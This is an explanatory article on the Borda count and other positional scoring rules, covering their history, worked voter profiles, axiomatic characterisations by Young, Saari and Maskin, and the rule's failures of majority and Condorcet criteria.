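# The Borda count: how it combines rankings, and how it differs from adding up utilities

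## What is the Borda count, and how do positional scoring rules work?

The Borda count is a voting rule for choosing among three or more options. Each voter ranks all the options from best to worst. An option gets one point for every option ranked below it on a ballot, and the option with the most points over all ballots wins. With four options, first place is worth three points, second place two, third place one and last place zero. The rule is named after Jean-Charles de Borda (1733–1799), a French mathematician and naval officer. It belongs to a family called positional scoring rules, in which an option's place on a ballot determines how many points it gets from that ballot.

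A Borda total resembles a sum of benefits across people, but each ballot gives only an order. A voter who barely prefers A to B may submit the same ranking as one who cannot stand B. Much of the interest in the rule is in how well a sum of ranks can substitute for a sum of benefits. An older dispute concerns whether the rule respects majorities.

### History and present use

Nicholas of Cusa, a churchman and philosopher, proposed the method several centuries before Borda. His *De concordantia catholica* (1433/34) sets out a detailed system for electing the king, and *Social Choice in Medieval Europe*, by McLean, Lorrey and Colomer, credits him with the Borda rule. Hägele and Pukelsheim worked out what would have happened if his system had been used. The French Academy of Sciences printed Borda's own paper in 1784, with a footnote saying that he first presented the ideas on 16 June 1770. Barnett's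 *The French Connection* reports the historian Brian's view that Borda probably did share the method then, though not in a published paper. The Marquis de Condorcet, the Academy's Permanent Secretary, opposed the method in a book of 1785, attributing it only to "a celebrated Geometer". He granted that it was very simple but objected that it could still go against the will of the majority, and Barnett recounts that he gave a counterexample. Social choice theory, the field that grew out of Borda's and Condorcet's work, took off only in the twentieth century, with Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*.

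By Barnett's account, the Academy adopted the Borda count for membership elections in 1795, on the advice of the statesman Pierre Daunou, and elected Napoleon Bonaparte under it. In 1800 Napoleon asked for a review of the balloting system. Daunou, who conducted it, changed his mind and reported against the method, and the Academy's successor body kept it for only some of its elections. Royal Holloway's *Jean-Charles de Borda*, which draws on a 1919 biography, describes a shorter period of use, from around year VI of the revolutionary calendar (1797–98) until the method's abandonment by year VIII. Today Slovenia, an example Shah mentions in his lectures on voting rules, uses the Borda count to fill two National Assembly seats, one for the Italian minority and one for the Hungarian minority. The Pacific state of Nauru elects its parliament with a variant that gives more weight to first places.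 Universities and professional societies use the Borda count for internal elections, and related rules, usually with extra points for top places, decide baseball's Most Valuable Player award and the Eurovision Song Contest.

### Rankings, profiles and scoring vectors

A ranking lists the options from best to worst, without ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* formally defines it by three properties: of any two options, one ranks above the other (completeness); if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C (transitivity); and no option ranks above itself. Three options can be ranked in six ways, and four in 24.

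A profile is the collection of all voters' rankings. The rules discussed here treat all voters alike, so we only need to know how many voters chose each ranking. Three options can be ranked in six ways, so six numbers describe the profile. We assume for now that every voter sincerely ranks every option.

A positional scoring rule for m options consists of a list of m numbers, the scoring vector (s₁, s₂, …, sₘ), with s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ sₘ. An option gets s₁ points from each voter who ranks it first, s₂ from each voter who ranks it second, and so on down the ballot:

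Score(x) = s₁ × (number of voters ranking x first) + s₂ × (number ranking x second) + … + sₘ × (number ranking x last)

The highest total wins. A lower place never earns more than a higher one, though it may earn the same. (If all the numbers were equal, every option would tie, so at least one step down must cost something.) Four vectors come up again and again:

| Rule | Vector for m options | Vector for three options |
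|---|---|---|
| Plurality | (1, 0, …, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Dowdall, or harmonic | (1, 1/2, 1/3, …, 1/m) | (1, 1/2, 1/3) |
| Borda | (m−1, m−2, …, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| Anti-plurality | (1, …, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |

Plurality, the familiar first-past-the-post rule, counts only first places. Anti-plurality counts only last places, and the option with the fewest wins. Nauru uses the Dowdall rule, which Desmond Dowdall, the country's Secretary for Justice, devised in 1971. Under this rule, the gap in points between consecutive places shrinks down the ballot, from half a point between first and second to a sixth of a point between second and third, whereas under the Borda count every gap is the same.

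A positional scoring rule can also give one point to each of the top k places and none to the rest. This is plurality when k = 1 and anti-plurality when k = m−1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with five voters in which changing k changes the outcome. Two voters rank the options A, D, B, C, two rank them B, D, A, C, and one ranks them C, A, B, D. A and B tie for the lead when k is 1 or 3, but D wins when k is 2, even though nobody ranks D first.

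Positional rules differ from score voting, in which voters grade each option on a fixed scale and the option with the highest average grade wins. Under a positional rule, voters only rank the options, and the rule sets how many points each place is worth.

### One profile, three winners

Suppose 15 voters rank three options as follows:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B | C |
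| 4 | A | C | B |
| 5 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | B | A |

A has six first places, no second places and nine third places. B has five, six and four. C has four, nine and two. Multiplying these counts by each vector gives the totals:

| Option | Plurality (1, 0, 0) | Dowdall (1, 1/2, 1/3) | Borda (2, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **6** | 9.00 | 12 |
| B | 5 | **9.33** | 16 |
| C | 4 | 9.17 | **17** |

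With the same ballots, A wins under plurality, B under Dowdall and C under Borda. C's Borda total, for example, is 4 × 2 + 9 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 17. A has the most first-place rankings but also the most last-place ones. Only four voters rank C first, but nine rank it second and two rank it last, so C does better the more points a rule gives for second place.

Borda, in *On elections by ballot*, started from a profile much like this one. Of his 21 voters, eight rank A first, seven B and six C, so A wins under plurality, even though the other 13 voters all rank A last. He compared B and C to two athletes who wear each other out and then lose to a third who is weaker than either. He thought plurality failed because voters who name only a favourite leave out everything else they think about the options, so he proposed asking for their full rankings.

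### Which changes to the points matter

Borda gave 1 point for a last place, 2 for the next place up, and so on. Most modern accounts start from 0 instead, which makes no difference to the result. Borda wrote the value of last place as a, the next as a + b, and the next as a + 2b, and remarked that a and b can be chosen freely.

The same holds for any scoring vector, as long as all ballots are complete. Multiply every entry by a positive number α and then add a constant β. Each of the n voters places each option exactly once, so each option collects β exactly n times, and its new total is

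α × (old total) + β × n

The second term is the same for every option, so it cannot change their order. The first term scales all the gaps between scores in the same proportion, and because α is positive, this also preserves the order. In the 15-voter profile, awarding 3, 2 and 1 points instead of 2, 1 and 0 raises each option's score by 15, to 27 for A, 31 for B and 32 for C.

When ballots are incomplete and unlisted options get no points, adding a constant to every score in the vector produces a different rule, because only the options a voter lists receive the constant. For example, if a voter lists only B, the points 2, 1, 0 put B two points ahead of both A and C, while 3, 2, 1 put B three points ahead.

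With complete ballots, one can therefore shift and rescale any scoring vector for three options into the form (1, t, 0), where t lies between 0 and 1. The result then depends only on t, which is how far the score for second place lies above the score for last, as a fraction of the gap between last and first. Plurality has t = 0, Dowdall t = 1/4 (after subtracting 1/3 from each entry and multiplying by 3/2), Borda t = 1/2 and anti-plurality t = 1. In the 15-voter profile, the totals become 6 for A, 5 + 6t for B and 4 + 9t for C. A wins if t is below 1/6, B wins if t is between 1/6 and 1/3, and C wins if t is above 1/3. The ballots don't determine which value of t is right. With m options, the designer of a rule has m−2 such numbers to choose, and so has more freedom when there are more options.

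### Reading Borda totals from head-to-head tallies

There is a second way to arrive at a Borda total. On a single ballot, an option's points equal the number of options below it, which is also the number of comparisons it wins on that ballot against the others taken one at a time. Add this up over all the ballots, and the Borda total is the number of times the option beats some other option anywhere in the profile. Write N(x, y) for the number of voters who rank x above y. Then

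Borda(x) = the sum of N(x, y) over all other options y

One can therefore fill in a table of head-to-head tallies and add along the rows. For the 15 voters:

| Votes for | against A | against B | against C | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| B | 9 | – | 7 | 16 |
| C | 9 | 8 | – | 17 |

The row sums match the Borda totals from before.

Borda proved for three options that ranking points and total votes in separate two-way elections put the options in the same order, and he observed that this extends to more options. Suppose y voters rank A first, x rank it second and z rank it third, with E voters in all. If these ranks earn 3, 2 and 1 points, A's total is 3y + 2x + z. Since x + y + z = E, this equals 2y + x + E, and E is the same for every option, so we can compare options by 2y + x. In separate two-way elections against B and C, A gets two votes from each voter who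 ranks it first, one from each who ranks it second and none from the rest, which also totals 2y + x. In Borda's 21-voter example, the options get 37, 42 and 47 points by ranking and 16, 21 and 26 votes in the two-way elections, each lower by 21, the number of voters. Borda thought the two methods equally informative and recommended ranking as less work, since ten options would need 45 separate elections.

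An option's Borda score also equals its total head-to-head votes when there are four options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces the subject with a profile of 21 voters. Seven of them rank option B first, nine rank it second and five rank it third, which gives B 21 + 18 + 5 = 44 points. Head to head, B gets 13 votes against A, 10 against C and all 21 against D, which also adds up to 44.

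We can therefore compute the Borda result without the full rankings, using only the number of people who prefer each option to each other one. These tallies aren't enough for plurality, because different sets of rankings can produce the same tallies but different first-place votes. If one voter ranks A, B, C and another ranks C, B, A, each of the three comparisons splits 1–1. The comparisons also split 1–1 if the two voters rank B, A, C and C, A, B. But the first places go to A and C in the first case, and to B and C in the second.

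To compare profiles of different sizes it helps to turn the votes into fractions. The pairwise share of x against y is the fraction of voters who prefer x to y, N(x, y)/n. The normalised Borda score of x is the average of its pairwise shares against all the other options, or its total divided by n(m−1):

normalised Borda(x) = [sum over y ≠ x of N(x, y)/n] / (m−1)

Expressed as a probability, the Borda score of x is the chance that a randomly drawn voter prefers x to another randomly drawn option. In the 15-voter profile, 9/15 of voters prefer C to A and 8/15 prefer C to B, so C scores the average of the two, 17/30, or about 0.57. B scores 0.53 and A scores 0.40. The options' scores always average one half, because the shares of voters preferring each option in a pair add up to one.

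### Majorities, irrelevant alternatives and utility

The same table of tallies can be used to find a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option by majority in head-to-head comparison. In the 15-voter profile, this is C, which beats A by 9 to 6 and B by 8 to 7. A Condorcet loser is an option that loses every head-to-head comparison, and here it is A, the plurality winner. Some profiles have neither. If three voters rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then majorities of two to one prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

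Condorcet counted how many of these contests an option wins, while Borda added up the votes it receives in them. Winning 8 to 7 therefore counts the same as winning 15 to 0 under Condorcet's approach, but under Borda's it earns 8 points rather than 15. Both approaches choose C in the 15-voter profile, but they disagree in some others.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the collective ranking of two options depend only on how voters rank those two. The Borda count violates this condition, as a small change to the 15 ballots shows. Suppose the two voters who rank A, B, C switch to B, A, C. No voter has changed how they rank B against C, and a majority of 8 to 7 still prefers C. But B's total rises from 16 to 18 while C's stays at 17, so B now wins. The result changed because two voters moved A below B, even though A comes last both before and after.

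Everything so far uses ordinal information, which includes the order in which a voter ranks the options but not how far apart they are. A cardinal utility is a number for how good an option is for someone, and the size of the difference between two utilities is meaningful. Suppose A, B and C have utilities of 10, 9 and 0 for one person and 10, 1 and 0 for another. Both people rank the options A, B, C, so their ballots are identical, although B is nearly as good as A for the first person and nearly as bad as C for the second.

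Average utility is the mean of an option's cardinal utility over all the people concerned. For B and these two people, it is (9 + 1)/2 = 5. For a fixed group, it ranks the options in the same order as the utilitarian sum, which is the mean multiplied by the number of people. Both calculations assume that utilities are comparable between people, so that one unit for the first person counts as much as one unit for the second. Philosophers and economists have long argued about this strong assumption.

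Average utility, majority preference and the Borda count can give three different answers for the same voters. In an example of score voting in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, five voters grade three options from 0 to 4. A has the highest mean grade, 2.6 against 2.4 for C, but three of the five voters grade C above A, and C also beats B, so C is the Condorcet winner. If the grades measured utility on a common scale, A would be best by average utility and C by majority preference. The Borda count uses only the order of each voter's grades, and A and C tie at six points each.

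## Why give every step in a ranking the same weight?

For three options, a single number t defines a positional rule: the value of second place when first place is worth 1 and last place 0. The Borda count sets t at one half. Social choice theorists have mostly defended this choice with axioms, which are conditions a reasonable rule ought to meet. They have looked for sets of axioms that only the Borda count satisfies. The strength of this defence depends on the axioms, so the dispute is largely over a few of them.

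### Merging electorates

Smith, in 1973, and the economist Peyton Young, in 1975, showed why a method for combining rankings should give points for places at all. They relied on four conditions: anonymity, neutrality, consistency and continuity.

Anonymity means that the result doesn't depend on who cast which ballot. If Ann ranks A, B, C and Ben ranks C, B, A, they can exchange ballots without changing the result. Neutrality is the same idea applied to options. If we swap the names A and B on every ballot, A and B swap places in the result.

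Consistency applies when separate groups of voters are combined. If the north and south of a country both choose A, the whole country must choose A. The condition also covers ties. If any options win in both groups, exactly those options must win in the combined electorate. So if A and B tie in the north and A alone wins in the south, A alone must win overall.

Continuity requires that enough copies of an electorate that elects A alone outvote any fixed group of other voters. This excludes, for example, a rule that uses Borda points and breaks ties by counting first places. Suppose A and B tie for the lead on points in a committee, and A wins because it has more first places. Even if we merge a million copies of this committee, adding a single voter who ranks B, A, C makes B win on points.

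The rules that meet all four conditions are exactly those that give points for places. The argument for three options is roughly as follows. Anonymity lets us describe a profile by six counts, one for each possible ranking. Consistency means that if A wins in two profiles, A also wins in their sum. The profiles in which A wins therefore form a region without dents, and so do those in which B wins. A flat boundary can separate two such regions, so we can decide between A and B by checking whether some weighted sum of the six counts is positive. Neutrality makes the weights depend on the places of A and B, not on their names.

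These four conditions don't determine how many points each place earns. They don't even guarantee that a higher place earns more than a lower one, since a rule that gives 0 points for first place, 1 for second and 2 for third also meets them. Myerson (1995), in *Axiomatic derivation of scoring rules without the ordering assumption*, derived scoring rules without assuming that voters submit ranked ballots, using neutrality, consistency (which he calls "reinforcement") and a condition on overwhelming majorities. Consistency is therefore a reason to add up points, but not to space them equally.

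### How cancellation fixes the points

Young had already shown in 1974 that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies neutrality, consistency and two further conditions, faithfulness and cancellation. Faithfulness requires that when there is only one voter, that voter's top choice wins. Cancellation requires all the options to tie when every head-to-head comparison is a draw. If one voter ranks A, B, C and another ranks C, B, A, for example, every comparison splits 1–1, so A, B and C must tie.

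For a positional rule with three options, this two-voter example is enough to fix the points. A gets s₁ + s₃, B gets 2s₂ and C gets s₃ + s₁. They tie only if

s₁ + s₃ = 2s₂, or s₁ − s₂ = s₂ − s₃

so the step from first to second must equal the step from second to third. With the vector (1, t, 0), this means 2t = 1. If t is smaller, A and C share the win, and if t is larger, B wins alone. Cancellation on its own would still allow equal steps of zero, or equal steps in the wrong direction. Faithfulness excludes both.

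With four options, two opposite ballots show only that s₁ + s₄ = s₂ + s₃, which is also true of the unequally spaced points 10, 9, 1 and 0. In a larger example, three voters rank A, B, C, D; three rank C, B, A, D; and six put D first, with the other options below it in each of the six possible orders. Every comparison between two options splits 6–6. The last six voters give A and B the same number of points, so A and B tie only if 3s₁ + 3s₃ = 6s₂, the same equation as with three options. Moving D from last to first on the first six ballots, and from first to last on the other six, gives s₂ + s₄ = 2s₃ in the same way, so all three steps are equal.

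Young's theorem is about choosing winners. Nitzan and Rubinstein, in *A further characterization of Borda ranking method*, proved a similar result for ranking all the options, with monotonicity (roughly, that gaining support never hurts an option) in place of faithfulness. They did not assume that voters' preferences are transitive, so their result also covers voters who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

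Cancellation can declare a tie between options whose average utilities differ, though. In the two-voter example, neither voter ranks B last. If both like B nearly as much as their favourite, it has the highest average utility of the three, and if both dislike it nearly as much as their last choice, it has the lowest. The ballots are identical in both cases, so declaring a tie avoids guessing between them. Whether equal steps are also the best guess on average is a separate statistical question.

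### Opposite rankings and complete cycles

The mathematician Donald Saari defended the Borda count by appeal to symmetry. He argued that two patterns of ballots give no reason to prefer any option to another, so adding or removing them should not change the result. One is a pair of opposite rankings, such as A, B, C and C, B, A. The other is a complete cycle, in which three voters rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B.

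Every positional rule passes the test with cycles, because each option appears once in each place. Plurality fails the test with opposite rankings. In the 15-voter profile of the previous section, A has 6 first places, B has 5 and C has 4, so A wins under plurality. If we add two voters who rank B, A, C and two who rank C, A, B, the first places become 6, 7 and 6, and B wins. The Borda count gives each option four more points, so the order stays the same. With three options, opposite rankings cancel only if s₁ + s₃ = 2s₂, and the Borda count is the only positional rule that meets this condition.

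Majority comparisons behave the other way round. Opposite rankings cancel in every head-to-head contest, but cycles do not. Here is what happens to the 15-voter profile if we add two complete cycles, or six voters:

| | Original 15 voters | With two cycles added |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 6–9 | 10–11 |
| B against C | 7–8 | 11–10 |
| C against A | 9–6 | 13–8 |
| Borda totals of A, B, C | 12, 16, 17 | 18, 22, 23 |

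The six new voters, taken together, treat all three options alike, yet they change the Condorcet winner from C to B. C remains the Borda winner.

The example also shows that no anonymous and neutral rule can be consistent and always elect a Condorcet winner. Such a rule must elect C among the first 15 voters. Among the other six it must declare a three-way tie, because renaming A as B, B as C and C as A only reshuffles their ballots. If the rule is consistent, C must then win overall, but B is the Condorcet winner among all 21 voters.

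### The majority-rule reply

A defender of majority rule can answer that four of the six voters prefer B to C and two prefer C to B. Discarding those preferences when the merged electorate decides between B and C overrules 11 voters in favour of 10. On this view, a tie within a group may come from conflicting majorities, and such a tie need not stay neutral once other voters join. The failure of consistency is then unsurprising, because the merged electorate has majorities that neither part had.

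Saari's side replies that pairwise-majority methods use only the majority comparisons, while positional methods draw on complete rankings, a point Goto and Nakada (2026) credit him with stressing in *Recursive Borda Aggregation*. The contrast is weaker for the Borda count, which can be computed from the head-to-head tallies alone, but majority rule does ignore the size of each win. In the enlarged profile, C beats A by five votes and loses to B by only one. A defender of majority rule has to maintain that the five-vote margin is no reason to choose C over B.

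One can also accept majority rule and keep a weaker form of consistency. Goto and Nakada study rules that compute Borda scores, remove the options with poor scores, and recompute the scores for the rest. They require consistency only in each decision about which options to remove. Baldwin's rule removes the option with the lowest score in each round, and Nanson's removes every option whose score is no higher than the average (unless all are tied). None of the rules in their class is fully consistent, but these two always elect a Condorcet winner when there is one. A Condorcet winner gets more than half the votes in every comparison, so its Borda score is always above average and neither rule removes it. In the 21-voter profile, both rules remove A, and B then beats C by 11 to 10.

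According to Goto and Nakada, Smith showed in 1973 that, among rules that eliminate options by positional scores, only those using Borda scores can guarantee the election of a Condorcet winner. Someone who thinks that majorities should decide therefore still has a reason to space the points equally when using them for elimination.

### Arrow's theorem and a weaker independence condition

Young's conditions do not include independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is central to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1950–51. Arrow considered rules that turn voters' rankings into a collective ranking. Besides independence, he required that a rule produce a ranking for every possible combination of voters' rankings, that it rank A above B if all voters prefer A to B (the Pareto principle), and that there be no dictator, a voter whose strict preferences always prevail. With three or more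 options, no rule meets all four conditions. The Borda count meets all except independence. Majority comparison meets independence but fails to produce a ranking when the majority preferences form a cycle.

In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, the economist Eric Maskin (2025) argues that Arrow's condition is too strong. He takes its main justification to be that it prevents spoilers, and illustrates the spoiler problem with an example inspired by the 2016 Republican primaries. Suppose 40% of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Trump wins under plurality, although 60% prefer Kasich to him, because Rubio takes first-place votes from Kasich. If the 25% moved Rubio to the bottom of their ballots, Kasich would win, even though no one had changed their mind about Kasich and Trump.

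In a second example, 45% of voters rank A, C, B and 55% rank B, A, C. Per 100 voters, A gets 145 Borda points and B gets 110. The 45% then change their ballots to A, B, C. B now gets 155 points and overtakes A, which still has 145. This breaks Arrow's condition, since nobody has changed the order of A and B. But C is not a spoiler, since no voter ranks it first. C no longer stands between A and B on 45% of ballots, and Maskin argues that this may be evidence of how strongly those voters prefer A.

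His modified condition therefore lets the collective ranking of A and B depend on which of them each voter ranks higher and how many options that voter puts between them, but on nothing else. The Borda count satisfies this condition because the difference between the points a voter gives A and B is always one more than the number of options between them. Plurality violates it. In the Republican example, the winner changes even though Rubio never stands between Kasich and Trump on the ballots that change. Runoff elections violate the condition for much the same reason.

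### Maskin's theorem

Maskin assumes that voters rank the options strictly and that there is a continuum of them, so that only shares of the electorate count. He proved that the Borda count is then the only rule producing a collective ranking that meets all of these conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule produces a ranking for every possible profile.
- Modified independence, as above.
- Anonymity and neutrality.
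- Positive responsiveness: if A rises relative to B on some ballots, it does not fall relative to B in the collective ranking, and if the two were level, A moves ahead.
- Ranking consistency: if separate groups arrive at the same collective ranking, without ties, the option at the top of it is also at the top for all the groups combined.
- Continuity: if A ranks at least level with B in a series of profiles that approach a limit, it ranks at least level with B at the limit.

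The Pareto principle and the absence of a dictator then follow.

Ranking consistency is much weaker than Young's consistency. Maskin knows of no rule in actual use that violates it. Several rules that always elect a Condorcet winner, including Baldwin's rule, satisfy it. He concludes that modified independence is what distinguishes the Borda count from other standard voting rules.

The proof for three options uses the same symmetrical patterns as Saari's argument. In a complete cycle, a third of the voters rank the options ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB. If the combined ranking put A above B, it would also have to put B above C, by neutrality and anonymity, because renaming A as B, B as C and C as A only reshuffles the ballots. Renaming again would put C above A, making the result a circle instead of a ranking. The same contradiction follows if B ranks above A, so A and B must tie. Two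 thirds of these voters place A one step above B, and one third place B two steps above A. One preference of two steps therefore offsets two preferences of one step, which is the Borda weighting.

Two opposite rankings must produce a tie between A and B, as swapping the names A and B shows. The swap turns the ballots A, B, C and C, B, A into B, A, C and C, A, B. Before and after the swap, one voter puts A one step above B and the other puts B one step above A, so modified independence requires the collective ranking of A and B to stay the same. But swapping the names should also reverse that ranking, and only a tie stays the same when reversed.

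Now let b₂ and b₁ be the shares of voters who place A two steps and one step above B, and let b₋₁ and b₋₂ be the shares who place B one step and two steps above A. A and B have equal Borda scores when

2b₂ + b₁ = b₋₁ + 2b₋₂

If we ignore changes in C's position that don't affect how many options lie between A and B, every combination of shares that satisfies this equation is a mixture of cycles and opposite rankings. Maskin uses ranking consistency and continuity to show that A and B still tie in the mixture. Positive responsiveness then implies that A ranks higher whenever the left side is larger, and B ranks higher whenever the right side is larger.

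With three options, the step from the symmetrical patterns to their mixtures does need an axiom of its own. The mathematician Gabriel Gendler devised a rule, which Maskin reproduces, that puts A above B when

(6 + b₂ + b₋₁)(2b₂ − b₋₁) + (6 + b₁ + b₋₂)(b₁ − 2b₋₂) > 0

This would be the Borda comparison if the factors beginning with 6 were equal, but they vary with the profile. Suppose that out of every 30 voters, 9 place A two steps above B, 4 place A one step above B, 12 place B one step above A, and 5 place B two steps above A. Both sides of the Borda equation equal 22/30, so Borda ties A and B. Gendler's rule, which meets all of Maskin's conditions except ranking consistency, puts A ahead. In *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (2024), Gendler constructs other three-option rules that satisfy modified independence and are far from Borda.

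This freedom disappears when there are four or more options. Gendler (2024), in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, proves that, for any finite number of voters, only three rules satisfy unrestricted domain, modified independence, anonymity and neutrality: the Borda count, the reversed Borda count, and a rule that always declares a complete tie. Adding the Pareto principle leaves only the Borda count. A critic therefore cannot avoid the Borda count just by rejecting ranking consistency or continuity, and has to object to one of the conditions above.

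### Are the options in between relevant?

Modified independence is the natural assumption to challenge, and a defender of majority rule has a good example against it. In the complete cycle A, B, C; B, C, A; C, A, B, candidates A and B tie. If the third voter moves C from first to last, that ballot becomes A, B, C. C is not between A and B on that ballot before or after the move, so modified independence requires A and B to stay tied. Any rule that satisfies this condition, along with anonymity and neutrality, must therefore deny A an outright win, even though two of the three voters now rank A first. Maskin's side can answer that the second voter places A two steps below B, while the other two place A only one step above B. This answer works only if a two-step gap really is evidence of a stronger preference than a one-step gap.

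A defender of Arrow's condition denies this. In the 45–55 example, a majority prefers B to A throughout, and A wins in one case only because a minority ranked C between them. The defender can say that those voters' opinion of C has no bearing on whether A is better than B. The number of options in between also depends on which options someone put on the ballot. Maskin traces an older doubt behind this objection to Lionel Robbins, the economist who rejected cardinal utility in 1932 and whom Arrow followed. If a person claims to prefer A to B, we can offer both and see which one they take, but we have no comparable test for how much they prefer it.

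Maskin accepts that strength of preference is hard to observe directly, so he wants to infer it from rankings. He argues that if we know nothing in advance that distinguishes the options, we should expect a voter to prefer A to B more strongly when she ranks C between them. A defender of Arrow can reply that we usually do know something about the options by the time we vote. Maskin answers that a society chooses its voting rule well before it knows which options it will face. He adds that even if strength of preference has no place in political elections, it is central to much of welfare economics, to which Arrow's theorem also applies.

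Keeping Arrow's condition also means giving up one of the other three conditions in his theorem. Anyone who rejects both dictatorship and rules that ignore unanimous preferences must accept that some profiles yield no collective ranking. Arrow's condition and Maskin's coincide in one restricted setting, where every ballot is ABC, BCA or CAB, because the order in which a voter ranks two options then determines how many lie between them. Maskin shows that on those ballots the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies Arrow's independence together with anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness.

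Equal steps also determine how much one voter's preference counts against another's. Maskin points out that under the Borda count, one voter who places A two steps above B exactly offsets two voters who place B one step above A. None of his conditions refers to comparisons between people. The two-to-one ratio follows only from the conditions together, and a critic who accepts each condition separately may still find the ratio arbitrary.

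## Can the winner be an option that most voters reject?

Under the Borda count, a few voters who rank B far above A can outweigh a larger number who rank A just above B. The Borda winner can therefore lose head-to-head to a Condorcet winner, even one that most voters rank first. Most voters may also rank the Borda winner second to last. But an option can't win if most voters rank it last. It also can't win if it loses every head-to-head contest, and the Borda count is the only positional scoring rule that guarantees this.

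### A majority's first choice can lose

Suppose three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A. The Borda totals are 6 for A, 7 for B and 2 for C, so B wins although 60% of the voters rank A first. This violates the majority criterion, which requires an option to win if more than half of the voters rank it first. In *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, Fox and Bruyns (2025) say that the Borda count is most often criticized for such failures.

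There is a limit to how large the overruled majority can be. Let p be the share of voters who rank A first among m options. The worst case for A is that all of them rank B second, while everyone else ranks B first and A last. A then averages p(m−1) points per voter and B averages p(m−2) + (1−p)(m−1), so B is ahead when

p < (m−1)/m

With three options, B can overtake A if fewer than two thirds of voters rank A first. With ten, A can lose even if 89% rank it first. This requires the majority to agree on B as second choice and the minority to rank A last, whether sincerely or tactically. More generally, for any two of m options, B can outscore A only if the share of voters who prefer A to B is below (m−1)/m.

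The share of first-place votes below which an option can lose depends on the positional rule. Suppose there are three options, first, second and third place earn 1, t and 0 points, and a share p of voters rank A first. In the worst case for A, those voters all rank B second, and everyone else ranks B first and A last. A then averages p points and B averages pt + 1 − p, so A can lose when p is below 1/(2 − t). This limit is 1/2 for plurality, 4/7 for Dowdall, 2/3 for Borda and 1 for anti-plurality, so plurality is the only one of these rules that always elects a majority's first choice. As the number of options grows, the Borda limit approaches 1, while the Dowdall limit stays below 2/3.

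Fox and Bruyns consider Borda variants with a larger gap between first and second place, partly to make majority failures less likely. One variant doubles the points with each step up the ballot. With three options, the points are 4, 2 and 1 (t = 1/3), and an option that at least 60% of voters rank first will at worst tie for the win.

### Condorcet's 81 voters

In the five-voter example, A is also the Condorcet winner, and plurality would have elected it. Condorcet found a profile in which no positional rule puts the Condorcet winner ahead:

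| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A | B | C |
| 1 | A | C | B |
| 29 | B | A | C |
| 10 | B | C | A |
| 10 | C | A | B |
| 1 | C | B | A |

A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21. But B has 109 Borda points and A has 101. To see what other rules would do, we can count places. A has 31 first places, 39 second places and 11 last places. B has 39, 31 and 11. Since they have equally many last places, the difference between their scores is

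Score(B) − Score(A) = 8 × (s₁ − s₂)

B's score minus A's is never negative, because second place can't earn more points than first. Anti-plurality gives A and B the same score, and every rule that gives more points for first place than for second puts B ahead. Peter Fishburn generalised the example in 1974. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proved that for any number of options m ≥ 3, there is a set of rankings with a Condorcet winner in which every scoring rule gives at least m−2 other options a higher score than that winner.

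Saari's cancellation argument favours B here. Ten voters for each of the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B form ten complete cycles, and one voter for each of A, C, B; C, B, A; and B, A, C form a cycle in the opposite direction. Removing these 33 voters leaves 20 who rank A, B, C and 28 who rank B, A, C, so B clearly wins among those left. The ten cycles contribute 20 votes to 10 for A over B, and without them A would not have its majority of one. The dispute over cycles is about whether those ten extra votes should count. Risse (2005), in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, defends majority rule against Saari's objections.

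A Borda winner can also lose to several options at once, as in this profile of 11 voters:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | D | B | C |
| 2 | A | D | C | B |
| 3 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | B | A | D |

The Borda totals are 21 for A, 18 for B, 17 for C and 10 for D. A wins, although six of the 11 voters prefer both B and C to it. Its narrow losses, 5 to 6 each time, cost it less than it gains by beating D 11 to 0. (D is a spoiler here: if we remove it and recount, B wins.)

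### Why a Borda winner can't lose every contest

If A had also lost to D, it could not have won. An option's normalised Borda score is its average pairwise share against the others. These scores average one half across all the options, so the highest is at least one half. A Condorcet loser has a share below one half in every contest, so its score is below one half and some other option must score higher.

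An option that more than half of the voters rank last is always a Condorcet loser, because those voters prefer every other option to it. The Borda count therefore never elects it. A Condorcet winner always scores above one half, so it never finishes last. *Another perspective on Borda's paradox* (Diss and Tlidi, 2016) credits this last result to Daunou in 1803, a few years after he had reported against using the method at the Academy.

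A Condorcet loser doesn't always come last in a Borda count. Suppose four voters rank A, B, C; three rank B, C, A; and two rank C, B, A. A loses to both B and C by 5 votes to 4, but it finishes second, with a Borda total of 8 against 12 for B and 7 for C.

### The Borda paradox

In this nine-voter profile, plurality elects A with four first places, against three for B and two for C, although the other five voters rank A last. A is therefore a Condorcet loser, and electing one is called the strong Borda paradox, after Borda's example with 21 voters. In that example, plurality ranks the options A, B, C, while majority comparisons rank them C, B, A. Diss and Tlidi call such a complete reversal the strict Borda paradox.

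Under plurality, the problem gets worse as the number of options grows. With m options, the winner needs just over 1/m of the first places if the others split the rest evenly, and all the remaining voters may rank it last. With ten options, that can be nearly 90% of voters. Under the Borda count, at most half of the voters can rank the winner last, however many options there are.

Smith proved in 1973 that the Borda count is the only positional rule under which a Condorcet winner never finishes last. Fishburn and Gehrlein proved in *Borda's rule, positional voting, and Condorcet's simple majority principle* (1976) that it is also the only one that never elects a Condorcet loser. Diss and Tlidi note that both results assume a sufficiently large electorate, since a rule whose points fall in nearly equal steps may violate these properties only when there are many voters.

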